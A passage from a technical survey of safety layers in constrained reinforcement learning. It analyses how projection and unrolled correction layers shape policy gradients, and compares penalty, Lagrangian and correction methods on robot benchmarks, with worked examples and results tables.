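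The model-based filter's failures are harder to interpret. On the cart-pole, it used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, and in one tracking test there were more violations with the filter than without it. On the double integrator its model was exact, but at n = 2 its solver found no feasible plan. The noise affected only the proposals, which a predictive safety filter can reject, so with an exact model and a sound terminal safe set it should not run out of feasible plans, apart from numerical error. Yin and colleagues blame the filter's short planning horizon, but the terminal safe set is meant to compensate for a short horizon.

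Wabersich and Zeilinger's original design also includes the shorter backup plans. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) later added a version with softened constraints that always has a solution and guides the system back to safety. A baseline with either feature might have done better.

The water tanks are a fairer comparison because their model was accurate. All three filters prevented every violation on the tanks. At n = 5, the intervention was 9.3 for the model-based filter, 25.3 for Yin and colleagues' filter and 54.9 for the neural network. But Yin and colleagues' filter did not always intervene less than the neural network. When balancing the double integrator at n = 2, its intervention was 4.5 and the network's was 2.9, although a limit was broken at 17.7% of steps with the network.

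The clearest advantage of Yin and colleagues' filter is its lower computing load. It needed between 21,200 and 59,900 arithmetic operations per decision, depending on the system, compared with about 85,000 for the neural network and between 1.04 and 2.57 million for the model-based filter. The filter's counts are for the truncated solver, and running it to convergence, as the certificate assumes, would take more operations.

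## How training signals pass through the layer

A layer that corrects actions also affects what the policy can learn. If training passes gradients through the layer, the actor's update has three factors:

change in θ ∝ average over states of (∂â/∂θ) × (∂a*/∂â) × (∂Q/∂a).

The middle factor is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the proposal â into the resulting change in the executed action a*. Any part of the critic's gradient that this matrix zeroes out never reaches the policy network.

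### What exact projection removes

As implicit differentiation showed, linear constraints let the executed action move only along the active boundaries. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the general form of the Jacobian. Let the columns of a matrix N be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the boundaries. After a small change dâ in the proposal, the executed action moves by Nn for some list of numbers n. The existing correction is perpendicular to N and so has no effect on the choice of n, and the nearest point is the one with n = Nᵀdâ. Therefore

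da* = NNᵀ dâ.

The matrix NNᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the boundaries and removes the rest. It is symmetric, so the backward pass does the same to the critic's gradient.

In the two-motor example, with a shared limit of 1, moving along the boundary shifts power from one motor to the other. If the critic's gradient is (1, 2), the layer removes the perpendicular part, (1.5, 1.5), and passes only the part along the boundary, (−0.5, 0.5), to the policy. If two different constraints are active on a two-component action, N has no columns and the policy receives no gradient. The same happens when one constraint is active on a single-component action, such as the torque on a pendulum.

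Curved constraints also weaken the part of the training signal that runs along the boundary. The Jacobian becomes N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ, where H is the identity matrix plus the curvature of the active constraints, weighted by their multipliers. Suppose the action must stay within 1 unit of the origin and the proposal is 2 units away. Moving the proposal sideways by 0.1 moves the executed action by only 0.05.

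Gros and colleagues proved that leaving this Jacobian out of a deterministic policy's update biases the gradient. The update then also moves the proposed action perpendicular to the constraint boundary, which cannot change the executed action in that state. But the network uses the same parameters in every state, so this part of the update can change the actions in other states.

They also found that when a method has no policy network and chooses the action with the highest Q, projecting that action does not generally give the best feasible one. With the earlier return of a₁ + 2a₂, the best action without the shared limit is (1, 1). Its projection, (0.5, 0.5), gives a return of 1.5, while the best feasible action, (0, 1), gives 2. They recommend maximising Q directly over the safe set.

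### Action aliasing

The proposals (1, 0.85), (0.8, 0.65) and (0.6, 0.45) all lead to the same executed action, (0.575, 0.425). The robot therefore receives the same reward and reaches the same next state, however far the proposal was from the feasible set. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. The proposals that share an executed action form a line at a flat boundary and a wedge at a corner. For example, if neither component may exceed 1, every proposal with both components above 1 becomes (1, 1).

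Aliasing can leave the policy stuck at a poor action. Suppose the two motors work best at (0.2, 0.2), well inside the feasible set, and the return is −(a₁ − 0.2)² − (a₂ − 0.2)². From the proposal (1, 0.85), gradients through the projection can shift power between the motors but cannot change the proposal's total of 1.85. The proposal moves to (0.925, 0.925) and the executed action to (0.5, 0.5). There the critic's gradient is (−0.6, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the boundary, so the update is zero. Reducing power to both motors would increase the return, but the policy gets no signal to do so from that state. Researchers call this the *zero-gradient problem*. Updates from other states may still move the proposal, because all states share the network's parameters.

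When the best action lies on the boundary, aliasing does less harm. If the return is a₁ + 2a₂, the surviving gradient moves the executed action towards the best action, (0, 1). The proposal may remain infeasible, but the layer corrects it every time.

### Projection in the policy or in the environment

Markgraf and colleagues also compared learning with the projection in the environment and in the policy. With the projection in the environment, the critic learns the value of proposed actions, Q(s, â), and must learn the projection's effect from data. With the projection in the policy, the critic learns the value of executed actions, Q(s, a*), and the gradient passes through the projection's Jacobian.

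The best achievable return is provably the same whether the layer is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, the state leads to a proposed action, the layer turns the proposal into an executed action, and the executed action leads to a reward and a next state. A given policy network therefore earns the same return, but this does not guarantee that training finds the best policy.

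For one class of algorithms, training is identical too. A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution and samples its proposal from it. Algorithms such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) make a sampled proposal more likely if it led to a better result than expected. They measure this by adding up terms of the form

r + γv(s′) − v(s),

where v(s) is the expected return from state s. None of these terms contains the action. The other part of the update is the gradient of the proposal's log-probability, and Gros and colleagues showed that using the probability of the uncorrected sample gives an unbiased estimate. The projection's Jacobian therefore appears nowhere. If both arrangements start with the same parameters, they make the same updates throughout training.

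Deterministic policies learn from the critic's slope, and how aliasing affects that slope depends on where the projection is. With the projection in the environment, a perfect critic would have no perpendicular slope, because aliased proposals all lead to the same action. But a real critic is a neural network trained on limited data, and its errors can leave a perpendicular slope that moves the proposal. With the projection in the policy, the Jacobian removes the perpendicular part exactly, regardless of the critic's accuracy. Critic errors can therefore reduce the harm from aliasing only when the projection is in the environment.

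Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a single state of a quadrotor task in which the best action was safe. They trained a critic and then updated one action 50 times. Without projection, the action reached the optimum. With the projection in the environment, the action stayed outside the safe set, and its projection was not the best safe action. With the projection in the policy, the action made no progress perpendicular to the boundary. In a similar test on a navigation task, the action eventually got stuck at a corner of the safe set.

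### Four tasks and two repairs

The full training runs used the pendulum, quadrotor, point robot and building environments from the timing tests, with TD3 for deterministic policies and A2C for stochastic ones. Each version was trained seven times, and every trained policy was evaluated on ten random seeds.

They tested two repairs for the projection in the policy. The *distance loss*, which Chen and colleagues had already used in PROF, adds w‖a* − â‖² to the policy's training loss. Gradient descent on this term moves the proposal towards the executed action, the direction along which the projection removes the gradient. However, the term's gradient shrinks as the proposal nears the boundary and is zero inside the safe set. In the example with the optimum at (0.2, 0.2), the proposal would approach (0.5, 0.5) and stay there.

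The *penalty critic*, their own proposal, is a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of future correction penalties, w‖a* − â‖² at each step, given the currently proposed action. Training lowers this estimate without passing its gradient through the projection. When the projection is part of the environment, the equivalent is to subtract the same penalty from the reward.

In single-state tests, the penalty critic moved the action into the interior of the safe set, while the distance loss moved it only to the boundary. This is probably because the critic is a neural network, which smooths its estimate across the boundary. An exact penalty critic would have the same perpendicular slope as the distance loss for an infeasible proposal, since later corrections depend only on the executed action.

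The table shows average test returns with TD3, where higher (closer to zero) is better. For each repair, it lists the best result among four weights w between 0.1 and 2.

| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, distance loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
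| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, placing the projection in the policy was clearly worse on three tasks, where several runs failed to converge. Both repairs helped on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one repaired version always matched or beat the projection in the environment with a reward penalty. However, choosing the best weight after seeing the test results favours the repaired methods, and the returns had large standard deviations, between 5 and 23.

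The distance loss did best for the point robot. The robot's fastest route passes close to the obstacles, so its best safe action usually lies on the boundary. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, where safe actions mostly also perform well.

Some policies achieved better returns without learning to avoid corrections. In the building, the projection corrected the unrepaired policy 23 times a day on average, and still made about 12 corrections a day with the best penalty critic. A reward penalty with the projection in the environment eliminated corrections at the two largest weights, but the return fell from −16.1 to about −21 or lower. A policy that uses the layer well may therefore achieve a higher return than one that no longer requires corrections.

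Aliasing also harms stochastic policies, even though their updates contain no Jacobian. With A2C, the pendulum's return was −177 in both arrangements. Applying the distance loss to the centre of the policy's distribution raised it to −7, but for the point robot every repair made A2C slightly worse.

Some of the printed A2C results for the building task look unreliable. The reward penalty and the penalty critic should have given identical results, as they did on the other three tasks, but they didn't. The distance-loss figures also match those for TD3 to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The TD3 comparison does not depend on these figures.

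### What survives K unrolled steps

An unrolled layer that stops early only partly removes the perpendicular gradient. In the two-motor layer from the section on unrolling, each step subtracts 0.25v from both motors, where v = a₁ + a₂ − 1 is the violation. If both motors' proposals rise by 0.1, v rises by 0.2 and the step subtracts an extra 0.05 from each, so half of the change remains after one step. If one proposal rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, v stays the same and the whole change remains.

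Each step therefore multiplies the perpendicular part of the gradient by 0.5 and leaves the part along the boundary alone. After K steps the perpendicular part is 0.5^K of its original size. With a critic gradient of (1, 2), the policy receives

(−0.5, 0.5) + 0.5^K × (1.5, 1.5).

| Depth K | Remaining violation | Perpendicular gradient kept | Gradient that reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 100% | (1, 2) |
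| 1 | 0.425 | 50% | (0.25, 1.25) |
| 2 | 0.2125 | 25% | (−0.125, 0.875) |
| 5 | 0.027 | 3.1% | (−0.453, 0.547) |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.1% | (−0.499, 0.501) |

In this layer, each unrolled step multiplies both the constraint violation and the gradient component perpendicular to the constraint boundary by 1 − η(g·g), where η is the step size and g is the constraint direction. Adding steps therefore brings the action closer to feasibility but weakens the perpendicular gradient by the same factor. Changing the step size does not avoid this trade-off. When g·g = 2, for example, a step size of 0.5 brings the action to the boundary in one step but removes the perpendicular gradient entirely, as exact projection does.

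The surviving signal helps only if it points toward the feasible set. When the best action is (0.2, 0.2), the perpendicular part points into the set, and a five-step layer lets the policy learn in that direction at about 1/32 of the normal rate. When the return is a₁ + 2a₂, more power always increases the return, so the perpendicular part pushes the proposal further outside the set. A shallow layer then needs a penalty to keep proposals close enough for its few steps to correct.

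### Steps of a constant size

For a linear constraint, each normalised step of the Unrolling Safety Layer subtracts the same vector from the action, because the direction g is the same everywhere. A small change in the proposed action therefore passes through all the steps unchanged, and the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix.

With Zhang and colleagues' step size of 0.05, the proposal (1, 0.85) takes nine steps to reach (0.55, 0.40). Raising the second motor's proposal to 0.89 gives (0.55, 0.44), so the executed action moves by the full 0.04. But raising it to 0.91 requires a tenth step, which gives (0.50, 0.41) and lowers the total power from 0.99 to 0.91. As the proposal's total keeps rising, the executed total repeatedly climbs to 1 and drops by about 0.1, until the layer reaches its step limit.

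The gradient reflects the ranges where the executed total rises with the proposal, but omits the drops between them. The policy therefore receives the critic's gradient at full strength, as if a larger proposal always led to a larger executed action, although on average the executed total does not rise. This avoids the zero-gradient problem, but leaves the gradient with no information about the limit. If more power earns more reward, training keeps pushing the proposal outwards, and the hinge penalty has to counteract this because the layer does not.

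The same is true of a learned cost critic that uses only ReLU activations, because the network is piecewise linear and its gradient is constant within each piece. A critic with smooth curves would add terms that depend on how its gradient changes direction.

All this matters only if training passes gradients through the layer, as in Zhang and colleagues' diagram but not in their printed algorithm.

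### A soft layer for training and an exact one for execution

In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) used separate layers to shape the gradient and to enforce the limits. Their system controls teams of three robots that carry a shared object, such as a table, through narrow spaces. Each robot chooses its movements with a small decision tree, so that people can inspect its decisions. An exact quadratic programme then corrects all the robots' actions together. Its constraints come from control barrier functions, which turn a limit on the state, such as a minimum distance from a wall, into linear limits on the next action.

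During training, a soft correction precedes the exact one. It finds the action a that minimises

½‖a − â‖² + (κ/2) × (sum of squared violations).

The objective's first term keeps the action near the proposal, and a larger weight κ brings the action closer to feasibility. The program unrolls a fixed number of Newton steps, which use both the slope and the curvature of the objective, and passes gradients through them.

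If the steps converge and one constraint is active, scaled so that its direction has length 1, the Jacobian multiplies the perpendicular part of the gradient by 1/(1 + κ), and the correction multiplies the violation by the same factor. With κ = 1, the two-motor proposal (1, 0.85) becomes (0.7875, 0.6375), as after one unrolled step in the table above. With κ = 31, both the action and the gradient match those after five steps. The soft correction thus has the same trade-off as any unrolled layer. Li and colleagues can accept a remaining violation because the exact programme removes it before the robots move.

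The training procedure has four steps:

1. The decision trees output their actions.
2. The soft correction moves these actions towards the feasible set.
3. The algorithm samples random actions around the result.
4. The exact programme corrects the samples, and the robots execute them.

The policy update uses the probability of the samples from step 3, so no gradient passes through the exact programme. Li and colleagues change κ during training to gradually reduce the remaining violation. After training, they remove the soft correction, and the trees' actions go directly to the exact programme.

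SAGE also contains a method that has nothing to do with projection. Robots that update their policies separately may work against the team's shared objective, so this method compares the separate updates with a joint one and reduces the difference between them. Li and colleagues tested both parts, separately and together, in nine simulated scenarios:

| Method | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Object dropped | Tree actions that break a constraint |
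|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | not measured |
| Exact correction only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| With team updates | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| With soft correction in training | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| With both (SAGE) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

The exact correction prevented almost all collisions but made the task harder, and the robots dropped the object more than twice as often. Adding the soft correction during training raised success by 8.4 percentage points and halved the share of tree actions that broke a constraint. The full system had the highest success rate, though its robots still dropped the object more often than robots without any correction.

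Li and colleagues also report that the soft correction reduced the size of the exact programme's corrections by 85%. Part of this reduction probably occurs because the soft correction moves the actions towards the feasible set before the exact programme receives them. With the soft correction removed, as in deployment, the average correction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 (38%), and the share of infeasible tree actions fell from 29% to 21%. The trees had learned part of the constraints but still relied on the exact programme.

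These tests do not isolate the effect of the Jacobian. Li and colleagues justify the soft correction by contrasting it with differentiating an exact projection, but none of their comparison methods differentiates one. The version with only exact correction applies the projection after random sampling, where a stochastic algorithm never needs the projection's derivative. The results show that training with a soft correction works better than training without one. Attributing the improvement to the factor 1/(1 + κ) would require a comparison with a differentiated exact projection or a simple distance loss.

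### Ways around the projection's gradient

Other methods keep an exact projection as a last resort but train the policy in ways that do not depend on its derivative.

*Frank–Wolfe updates* compute a better feasible action, then train the network to output it. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021), by Lin and colleagues, introduced this approach. The algorithm takes the critic's gradient at the current feasible action and finds the feasible point furthest in that direction. It moves part of the way to that point and uses the result as a training target. When the feasible set is convex, the target is always feasible.

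This fixes the two-motor example in which learning stopped at (0.5, 0.5). The critic's gradient there is (−0.6, −0.6), and the furthest feasible point in that direction is (0, 0). Moving a tenth of the way gives the target (0.45, 0.45), which is inside the feasible set. The network then learns to output this target instead of (0.925, 0.925), and the update doesn't use the projection's derivative.

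*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) later reported that networks trained with Frank–Wolfe updates proposed feasible actions 73% to 99% of the time across eight tasks. A deterministic method that relies on projection and a penalty did so 0% to 97% of the time. The drawback of Frank–Wolfe updates is computing time, since each one requires solving several optimisation problems.

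Hung and colleagues' own method uses acceptance–rejection, which samples actions from the policy and discards infeasible ones until it finds one that is feasible. This only requires testing the constraints, so the feasible set can have any shape. It also keeps distinct feasible actions distinct.

An untrained policy might propose almost no feasible actions, so the training data also include the rejected actions, recorded as if the system had stayed in the same state and received a penalty. Hung and colleagues prove that the best feasible policy of the original problem is still optimal with these additions, whatever the weight of the penalty, because that policy never proposes an infeasible action and so is never penalised.

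Their method needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programmes than most of the alternatives, but it did not always learn the constraints as well as Frank–Wolfe updates. On a simulated running robot, 78% of its proposals were feasible, compared with 97% for Frank–Wolfe, and its results varied much more between runs.

A *learned mapping* changes what the policy outputs. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) trains a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that converts random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution into actions. The training loss heavily penalises constraint violations and rewards spread-out outputs, which pushes the flow to cover the feasible set evenly without leaving it.

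The policy chooses the flow's input, and the flow converts it into an action. Because the flow is invertible, two inputs can give the same action only when the flow outputs an action that violates the constraints and the projection has to correct it. The critic learns the value of the inputs directly, so no gradient has to pass through the flow.

On eight tasks with known action constraints, between 0.01% and 5% of the flow's actions were infeasible during training. On the task where it did worst, the rate was 5%, compared with 10% to 74% for four other methods. The flow was also about ten times faster than solver-based methods when the constraints were not convex. An earlier flow trained on examples of feasible actions did better on one task, with 0.03% infeasible actions against 1.7%.

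How the layer corrects actions matters most when training uses no critic, because a critic's errors could hide the loss of gradient information. Some simulators can compute exactly how a change in action affects later states and rewards, and *analytic-gradient* methods train the policy on these derivatives. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) combined such a method with two kinds of safety layer. Every gradient passes through the layer, so exact projection removes the part perpendicular to the constraint boundary whenever it corrects an action.

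Walter and colleagues' alternative, the *ray mask*, shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre of the safe set. If a motor accepts values from −1 to 1 and only values from −0.25 to 0.25 are safe, the layer multiplies every proposal by 0.25. Different proposals always give different actions, and they prove that the Jacobian has full rank wherever it exists, apart from a tiny region around the centre. In this example, the gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size but never vanishes. However, the layer also changes proposals that are already safe, so 0.2 becomes 0.05.

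Each combination had ten training runs. On the pendulum, which has a single-component action, two runs with exact projection never learned the task, and none failed with the ray mask. Adding the distance loss to the projection reduced the failures to one. On the quadrotor, the average return was −333 with projection, −251 with the ray mask and −157 without any safety layer. A version of the ray mask that changes safe actions less, combined with the distance loss, gave the best return of all the safety layers on the quadrotor, and all ten of its runs succeeded. However, pendulum training took about ten times as long with the ray mask as without a safety layer, compared with five times for projection.

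Walter and colleagues also tried replacing the ray mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix, which is the derivative of constant-size steps under a linear constraint. This kept the gradient at full strength and closed the gap to unprotected training on the quadrotor. But five of the thirty runs across their three tasks failed to learn, while none failed with the true Jacobian. They point out that the identity matrix gives the correct direction when the action with the highest reward is safe, but can lead to the wrong point on the boundary when that action is unsafe.

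## Reward and constraint satisfaction compared with penalty methods

If training with a penalty works well enough, the policy outputs feasible actions without a layer, and the controller runs faster. A layer is worth adding only if it results in fewer violations than a penalty alone, or more reward for the same number of violations.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the Unrolling Safety Layer should outperform methods that rely on a penalty alone. The layer corrects actions when the robot makes a decision, so it can catch mistakes that remain after training. The correction depends on the current state, whereas many Lagrangian methods use one multiplier for every state. The layer's penalty weight is fixed, which avoids the swings of a multiplier that keeps changing. The penalty also brings the proposed action close to a good one, so the correction needs to change it only slightly.

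### A mistake that training leaves behind

Suppose a single-component action a may not exceed 1 and the penalty weight κ is 5. If the return is −(a − 2)², the best action without the limit is 2, and the trained policy minimises

(a − 2)² + 5 max(0, a − 1).

At the limit, raising a increases the return at a rate of 2 and the penalty at a rate of 5. The policy therefore stops at a = 1, the best feasible action, which needs no correction.

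If the return is −4(a − 2)² instead, its slope is 8(2 − a). At the limit, a = 1, this slope is 8, which is greater than the penalty's slope of 5, so the policy moves past the limit. It settles at a = 1.375, where the two slopes are equal. More training does not help, because 1.375 is the exact minimum of the loss.

The layer can correct this violation. Exact projection gives an action of 1, and the Unrolling Safety Layer reaches 0.975 after eight steps of 0.05. That action lowers the return from −1.56 to −4.20, compared with −4 for the best feasible action. Most of the drop is unavoidable, because the policy's extra reward came from breaking the limit.

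A penalty weight of 8 or more would also have worked, but the designer of a real robot does not know this threshold. Even with a large enough weight, a network trained on limited data makes errors. The layer can correct an action that would violate the constraint, as long as the cost critic's estimate for that action is accurate.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* shows why average results after training can mislead. In one experiment, a vehicle had to track a path that would take it outside its safety limits, and each method produced ten trained models. A method with a small penalty and a Lagrangian method both tracked the path well in some episodes, but each produced at least one model that was unsafe in every episode. The paper's own method, which enforces the limits at every decision, was safe in all episodes. It does not use unrolled steps, so this result supports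 enforcing limits at decision time in general.

### One weight for many states

Suppose the two returns above belong to two equally common states of the same robot. The return is −(a − 2)² in state A and −4(a − 2)² in state B, and the action limit is 1 in both. A Lagrangian method with one multiplier λ for both states only has to bring the average action down to 1. It chooses a = 2 − λ/2 in state A and a = 2 − λ/8 in state B. The average of these actions is 1 when λ is 3.2.

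| Method | Action in state A | Action in state B |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier, λ = 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| A multiplier for each state, 2 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge penalty with κ = 5 | 1 | 1.375 |
| Hinge penalty, then exact correction | 1 | 1 |

With a single multiplier for both states, the robot is too cautious in state A and breaks the limit in state B. The hinge penalty avoids this trade-off because staying below the limit in one state does not offset exceeding it in another.

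The Lagrangian method that Zhang and colleagues tested limits the average of Q_c, the expected future cost, over recorded states, so low values in many safe states can offset a high value in an unsafe one. Each safe state can offset only a little, because costs are never negative. If 99 out of 100 states have Q_c = 0 and the last has Q_c = 10, the average is 0.1.

Unrolled optimisation layers adapt to each state, which gives them an advantage over ordinary Lagrangian methods that use one multiplier for all states. They don't have this advantage over Feasible Actor-Critic, a Lagrangian method from 2021 that trains a second network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state.

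### A weight that keeps moving

Because a multiplier keeps rising until the violations stop, it can end up larger than necessary, and the policy is then too cautious until the multiplier falls again.

For example, the earlier motor earns a return of 2 per unit of power a, and a is limited to 1. Training changes a at the rate 2 − λ and the multiplier λ at the rate a − 1. If both start at 1, a swings between 0 and 2 indefinitely. A curved return such as −(a − 2)² damps these swings. With a fixed hinge weight above 2, a moves back and forth across the limit by only about the size of one update.

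Zhang and colleagues saw such oscillations in their Lagrangian runs. Raising the multiplier's learning rate could make performance much worse, especially for Feasible Actor-Critic. They recommend changing the multiplier far more slowly than the policy, and used learning rates of 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy. For Feasible Actor-Critic, they updated the multiplier network once every 12 steps.

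With plain gradient steps at that rate, a multiplier that starts at zero needs 100,000 updates to reach 5 if the estimated cost exceeds the limit by 5 on average. Two of the tasks below ran for only about 100,000 steps, so the Lagrangian penalty may have been weak for much of that training. The Unrolling Safety Layer's penalty had its full weight of 5 from the start.

The designer still has to choose the fixed weight, κ. Zhang and colleagues also varied it on a car with a speed limit and on a driving simulator, and the learning curves again changed little once κ was large enough. The largest weight they plotted for the four-legged robot was 5, so that plot shows the danger of a small weight but not whether much larger weights are harmless.

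Lagrange multipliers can also work well. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of safe learning methods with three levels of tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO was the only one of several algorithms to meet every cost limit on levels 2 and 3. However, the limit was a total cost of 25 per episode, which allows individual violations.

### Why the starting point matters

In the one-dimensional example, the feasible set has a single boundary point, which is also the best feasible action. When the action has two components, as in the two-motor example, the nearest feasible action may yield much less reward than the best one.

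Suppose the return is −8(a₁ − 2)² − 2(a₂ − 2)², with the constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. Without the constraint, the best action is (2, 2). The table compares the exact projection of this action with the exact projection of the proposal that a penalty with κ = 5 produces.

| Action | a₁ | a₂ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal trained without a penalty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same proposal after correction | 1 | 1 | −10 |
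| Proposal trained with a penalty | 1.69 | 0.75 | −3.91 |
| The same proposal after correction | 1.47 | 0.53 | −6.57 |
| Best feasible action | 1.6 | 0.4 | −6.40 |

The correction subtracts the same amount from both components, although errors in a₁ reduce the return four times as much as errors in a₂. The penalty mainly lowers a₂, because errors there reduce the return less, but it leaves a violation of 0.44. Correcting this remaining violation gives a return close to the best. Using the correction without the penalty gives a much lower return.

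The result is still not optimal. Raising the penalty weight κ to at least 6.4 would remove the remaining loss by giving the best feasible action directly.

### Six simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared the Unrolling Safety Layer with four other safe learning methods and with unconstrained TD3. All of them used TD3 for the basic learning updates, and the cost was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The tasks were:

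- *SpeedLimit*: a four-legged robot runs along an avenue without going too fast or leaving the avenue.
- *Stabilization*: a cart balances a pole while keeping its angle and angular velocity small.
- *PathTracking*: a quadrotor follows a circle without leaving a rectangular area.
- *SafetyGym*: a point robot travels to a goal past eight circular hazards.
- *PandaPush*: a robot arm pushes a cube to a target without hitting a second cube on the way.
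- *SafeDriving*: a car follows markers without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road.

Each table entry gives the average return followed by the cost rate, which is the percentage of steps in a test episode that incur a cost. The averages are over five random seeds.

| Task | Unrolling Safety Layer | Dalal and colleagues' layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | Feasible Actor-Critic | Unconstrained |
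|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 966; 0.63% | 936; 12.73% | 966; 15.10% | 897; 27.17% | 979; 1.07% | 1,382; 95.34% |
| Stabilization | 228; 0.00% | 223; 6.98% | 204; 0.10% | 232; 0.03% | 214; 0.02% | 238; 12.89% |
| PathTracking | 242; 0.17% | 206; 18.79% | 229; 6.22% | 241; 5.77% | 218; 6.33% | 249; 48.40% |
| SafetyGym | 6.36; 1.49% | 13.64; 5.17% | 12.24; 4.06% | 12.28; 2.47% | 9.66; 1.84% | 13.65; 5.41% |
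| PandaPush | 0.96; 0.17% | 0.55; 6.28% | 0.89; 0.66% | 0.77; 6.28% | 0.92; 3.48% | 0.16; 12.56% |
| SafeDriving | 0.73; 0.85% | 0.73; 2.59% | 0.78; 2.83% | 0.74; 1.85% | 0.69; 0.66% | 0.80; 3.81% |

The Unrolling Safety Layer had the lowest cost rate on every task except SafeDriving. Over all of training, it also had the fewest violations on five tasks and tied with Feasible Actor-Critic on SafeDriving. These low violation counts make sense, since the layer also corrects actions during training.

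It clearly outperformed the ordinary Lagrangian method on SpeedLimit, PathTracking and PandaPush. On Stabilization, both methods almost eliminated violations, and the Lagrangian method had a slightly higher return.

Feasible Actor-Critic was a stronger baseline. On SafeDriving, it had fewer violations than the Unrolling Safety Layer but a slightly lower return. On SpeedLimit, it had a higher return, and its cost rate of 1.07% is not clearly different from the Unrolling Safety Layer's 0.63% because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also overlap on SafetyGym, where Feasible Actor-Critic's return was about 50% higher and the Unrolling Safety Layer's was less than half the unconstrained return. The Unrolling Safety Layer clearly outperformed Feasible Actor-Critic only on PathTracking and PandaPush.

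The comparison with Dalal and colleagues' layer is less informative. They designed it for a signal that rises before a violation, such as closeness to a wall. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no such warning, and a linear model of the next step cannot supply one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the layer's poor results to its linear approximation and one-step horizon. They also trained the linear model alongside the policy, whereas Dalal and colleagues trained it beforehand on random actions.

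One entry in the table may be a copying error. On PandaPush, Dalal and colleagues' layer and the Lagrangian method have the same cost rate and confidence interval (6.28 ± 4.44) but different returns.

The remaining cost rates are small but matter for a hard constraint. At 0.63%, a robot breaks the limit about six times in 1,000 steps. The Unrolling Safety Layer's measured rate reached zero only on Stabilization.

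### Which stage does the work

To separate the penalty from the correction, Zhang and colleagues trained each stage alone on two tasks:

| Version | SpeedLimit return | SpeedLimit cost rate | PathTracking return | PathTracking cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 966 | 0.63% | 241.7 | 0.09% |
| Penalty alone | 1,016 | 5.05% | 242.3 | 0.49% |
| Correction alone | 989 | 38.87% | 211.9 | 0.62% |
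| Neither | 1,382 | 95.34% | 244.8 | 24.20% |

On SpeedLimit, the penalty alone removed most of the violations. Adding the correction removed about seven-eighths of the rest and lowered the return by 5%. On PathTracking, the correction removed about four-fifths of the remaining violations and hardly lowered the return.

The correction alone worked badly on SpeedLimit, because an unconstrained robot runs far above the speed limit and its proposals are far from any feasible action. On PathTracking, where the proposals are closer to feasible actions, the correction alone prevented nearly all violations but had the lowest return of the four versions. This fits the two-component example, in which correcting a proposal trained only for reward gave a feasible but poor action.

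The cost critic's training may also have hurt the correction on SpeedLimit. In the printed algorithm, the critic estimates future cost as if the robot will follow its uncorrected policy after the current action. A policy trained only for reward will soon speed up again, so the estimated cost may exceed 0.1 whatever the robot does now. The layer would then take all twenty steps without finding an action that satisfies its constraint. A critic that accounted for later corrections might give better results.

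These figures support adding a correction to a penalty, although this lowers return somewhat, but they do not support replacing the penalty with a correction. A stronger penalty might have done as well, but the test did not include the penalty alone with a weight above 5 or a threshold below 0.1.

The figures also weaken the argument for a fixed weight. Zhang and colleagues describe their penalty stage as equivalent to Feasible Actor-Critic with the multipliers replaced by one constant. But on SpeedLimit, that stage alone had a cost rate of 5.05%, compared with 1.07% for Feasible Actor-Critic. The fixed weight did better only with the correction added. Nobody tested Feasible Actor-Critic with the same correction, a comparison that would have shown how much the choice of penalty matters.

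The PathTracking results differ between the two tables. For both stages together, the cost rate is 0.17% in the first table and 0.09% in the second. For the unconstrained policy, it is 48.40% in the first and 24.20% in the second. In both cases, the second table's cost rate and confidence interval are about half the size of the first's, but the cost rates over the whole of training match. Dividing the number of violations by a different episode length would produce this pattern. If the same factor applies to every row, the ranking of the four versions does not change.

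### GUARD's independent test

GUARD, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in 2024, tests the correction on many more robots, ranging from a simple point to a humanoid. All its methods build on TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The results cover 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard, with two random seeds for each and a target cost of zero.

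The table shows results for five of the nine robots on a task where they travel to a series of goals past eight fixed hazards. Each entry gives the final reward per episode, followed by the total cost per episode.

| Robot | Unconstrained | Unrolled correction | Lagrangian | Feasible Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2; 7.5 | 24.7; 7.0 | 25.5; 2.5 | 27.0; 2.2 |
| Four-legged | 59.4; 8.0 | 59.2; 9.2 | 35.0; 2.8 | 48.3; 5.7 |
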